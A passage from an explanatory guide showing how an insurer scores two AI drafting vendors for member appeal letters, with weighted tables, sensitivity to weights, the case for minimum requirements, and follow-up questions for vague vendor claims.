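The exact credits, and to some extent their order, are a matter of judgement. If the insurer's own test directly measures what it wants to know, such as how many drafts its staff could send unedited, the test should get full credit because an auditor could hardly do better. But the insurer can't learn from a trial on old appeals whether a vendor is hiding complaints from other customers. An auditor with only an ordinary customer's access should get no more than 0.5, because any customer could have run the same tests.

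A vendor earns credit for each claim separately. Birch's audit didn't cover letters in Spanish, so anything Birch says about them remains unverified until someone tests them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) similarly tell auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits.

### Scoring and weighting the rest

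The insurer marks each vendor out of ten on four criteria, then multiplies each mark by the credit for the evidence.

- **Drafting.** Staff could have sent 261 of Alder's 300 drafts without edits (87%) and 243 of Birch's (81%). The insurer thinks a product that scores 60% or less would save no time, so it gives one mark for every three percentage points above 60. Alder gets 9 and Birch gets 7. Both get full credit, because the trial measured this directly.
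- **Explanation.** The insurer deleted the relevant clause from copies of some files. Alder's letters often went on citing it, while Birch's seldom did. The marks are 4 and 8. The credit is 0.75, because the test shows what a letter depends on but not how the model arrived at it.
- **Known failures.** Alder's list of four failures without rates earns 4, with the credit for a vendor's document. Birch's nine failures have rates and come with test files, which the insurer reran with similar results. Birch gets 8, with the credit for a reproducible result.
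- **Outside checks.** Alder has none left. Birch's auditor read its logs and customer complaints and published the limits of the audit. Birch gets 7 with full credit, and loses marks because the audit left out Spanish.

The benchmark scores no longer count, because the trial measured drafting on the insurer's own files. The severe failures aren't counted again either, because both products met the minimum standard and the difference between three and four failures could easily be chance.

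Since the stakes are high, the insurer gives drafting 40% of the weight and the other criteria 20% each. Each criterion earns weight × mark × credit ÷ 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Alder: mark × credit | Alder's points | Birch: mark × credit | Birch's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 36 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 28 |
| Explanation | 20 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 6 | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 12 |
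| Known failures | 20 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 2 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 8 |
| Outside checks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 14 |
| **Total (illustrative)** | 100 | | **44** | | **62** |

Alder scores eight points higher than Birch on drafting but 26 points lower on the other criteria combined. If Alder commissioned an audit as good as Birch's, it would gain 14 points and trail by only four, 58 to 62.

### When the ranking flips

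Some of the insurer's advisers will think a 40% weight is too low for drafting. The next table changes that weight and splits the remainder equally among the other three criteria.

| Weight on drafting | Weight on each other criterion | Alder (illustrative) | Birch (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 32.5 | 60 |
| 40% | 20% | 44 | 62 |
| 70% | 10% | 67 | 66 |
| 85% | 5% | 78.5 | 68 |

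The exact crossing point is easy to find. Alder leads by two marks on drafting, while Birch leads by 13 marks across the other three criteria, or 13/3 on average. If *w* is the share of the weight on drafting, the vendors tie when

2*w* = (13/3)(1 − *w*), so *w* = 13/19, or about 68%.

Two advisers who would give drafting 50% and 30% therefore don't need to agree on the weight, because both would choose Birch. How they divide the remaining weight doesn't matter either. With drafting at 40%, Birch wins by at least ten points even if all of the other 60% goes to the criterion where its lead is smallest.

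The marking scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the insurer had divided the percentages by ten, giving Alder 8.7 for drafting and Birch 8.1. The crossing point would move from 68% to about 88%. With 70% of the weight on drafting, Birch would then win by nearly nine points instead of losing by one, even though the letters were the same. The insurer should set both the scale and the weights before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to make a favourite win.

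### Why minimum requirements are safer than a single total

A weighted total lets a vendor make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another, which is reasonable for some weaknesses. For example, a buyer might reasonably accept slightly clumsier drafts in exchange for a better list of failures, because staff can fix clumsy sentences.

However, better drafting can't make up for a missing log, because without one the insurer couldn't check a letter that a member disputes.

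If Alder had refused to fix anything and there were no minimum requirements, it could still have won. With 75% of the weight on drafting, it would have beaten the other vendor by 67.5 to 66.7 even with zeros for explanation, known failures and outside checks. The insurer would have bought a product whose letters it couldn't check, and the total score would not have shown the problem. Minimum requirements prevent this whatever the weights are. They also give vendors a clear reason to improve, as Alder did when it added the policy passages to its log.

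Minimum requirements can be unfair to products near the cutoff. A product with six severe failures passes and one with seven is excluded, although the two may be equally reliable. The insurer can reduce this problem by testing a second sample when a result is close to the cutoff. The insurer could also make the mistake of setting so many requirements that no vendor meets them, or of copying one from a checklist without noticing that it excludes a good vendor for no benefit. For instance, requiring an independent audit of every integrator would rule out most small companies. The insurer therefore requires a statement of limits only for tests that a vendor chooses to cite, and gives points for an audit instead of requiring one.

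### The same vendors for internal drafting

The insurer also wants a tool to help its staff draft meeting agendas and office announcements. The person who asks for a draft knows the facts and reads the result before sending it. A mistake might cause confusion about a meeting room, and a second email would correct it.

Few of the earlier minimum requirements matter here. The insurer still needs terms that protect its data, and it should be able to cancel at short notice. It doesn't need to know which passage the model used to suggest a date for the summer party. For small purchases, the Open Contracting Partnership recommends focusing on standard security and compliance documents, commitments on service and support, and clear costs.

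Drafting ability can reasonably get 85% of the weight. The insurer should test the products again on drafting announcements, since skill with appeal letters is weak evidence of skill with announcements. If the marks are the same as before, Alder wins by 78.5 to 68. It would still win if it were judged on its first bid and got no marks for anything except drafting.

The benefit is small. If staff write 5,000 drafts a year and Alder's product again produces usable text 87% of the time, against 81% for Birch's, choosing Alder will leave them 300 fewer drafts to fix. At ten minutes per draft, that saves 50 hours a year. Reading audit reports and checking failure lists could easily take up much of that time, and errors in this use do little harm.

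The insurer could therefore buy Alder's product for internal drafting and Birch's for appeal letters. It would have to stop staff from using Alder's product for other work, perhaps by blocking its access to claims files. If someone later proposes using Alder's product to write to members, the insurer should reassess the stakes from the beginning.

### Weak answers and what to ask next

Vendors can give a weak answer without saying anything false. The first five answers below come from real FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues quote, and the other three are invented but typical.

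| The vendor's answer | What is wrong with it | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Nobody can tell what the vendor tested or what counted as accurate | How many responses did you test, on what files, and who marked them? Can we rerun the test? |
| A "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | It measures speed, though the question was about performance | How many reports contained a serious error before and after the change? |
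| Results "totally depend on the use case" | It may be true, but it predicts nothing | Here are 20 sample files. Which would you expect to go wrong, and why? |
| Bias is managed by "a mandatory human review process" | The vendor hasn't shown that the reviewers catch anything | How long do they spend on each output, and how many planted errors did they find? |
| Training used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" | It would fit almost any language model | Which developer's model do you use, which version, and what has the developer told you about it? |
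| "Our model explains its reasoning" | The explanation may not describe what caused the output | When you changed the input, how often did the explanation correctly account for the change in the answer? |
| "We are SOC 2 certified" | The report covers internal controls, not whether the letters are right | Which of your tests measured wrong reasons in letters, and may we see the results? |
| "That's proprietary" | The phrase could cover anything from source code to customer complaints | Which part is secret, and will you show us the rest under a confidentiality agreement? |

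A vendor with a good product may still give a vague first answer. Someone in marketing may have filled in the form, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that many vendors couldn't answer questions about training because they had built on another company's model. In that case, the insurer should ask to see the vendor's request to the developer, which shows that the vendor tried to get an answer even if the developer never replied.

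The insurer should put its follow-up questions in writing and set a deadline. If the second answer is as vague as the first, the claim counts as a bare assertion and earns no points. If the claim was needed to meet a minimum requirement, the vendor is disqualified.
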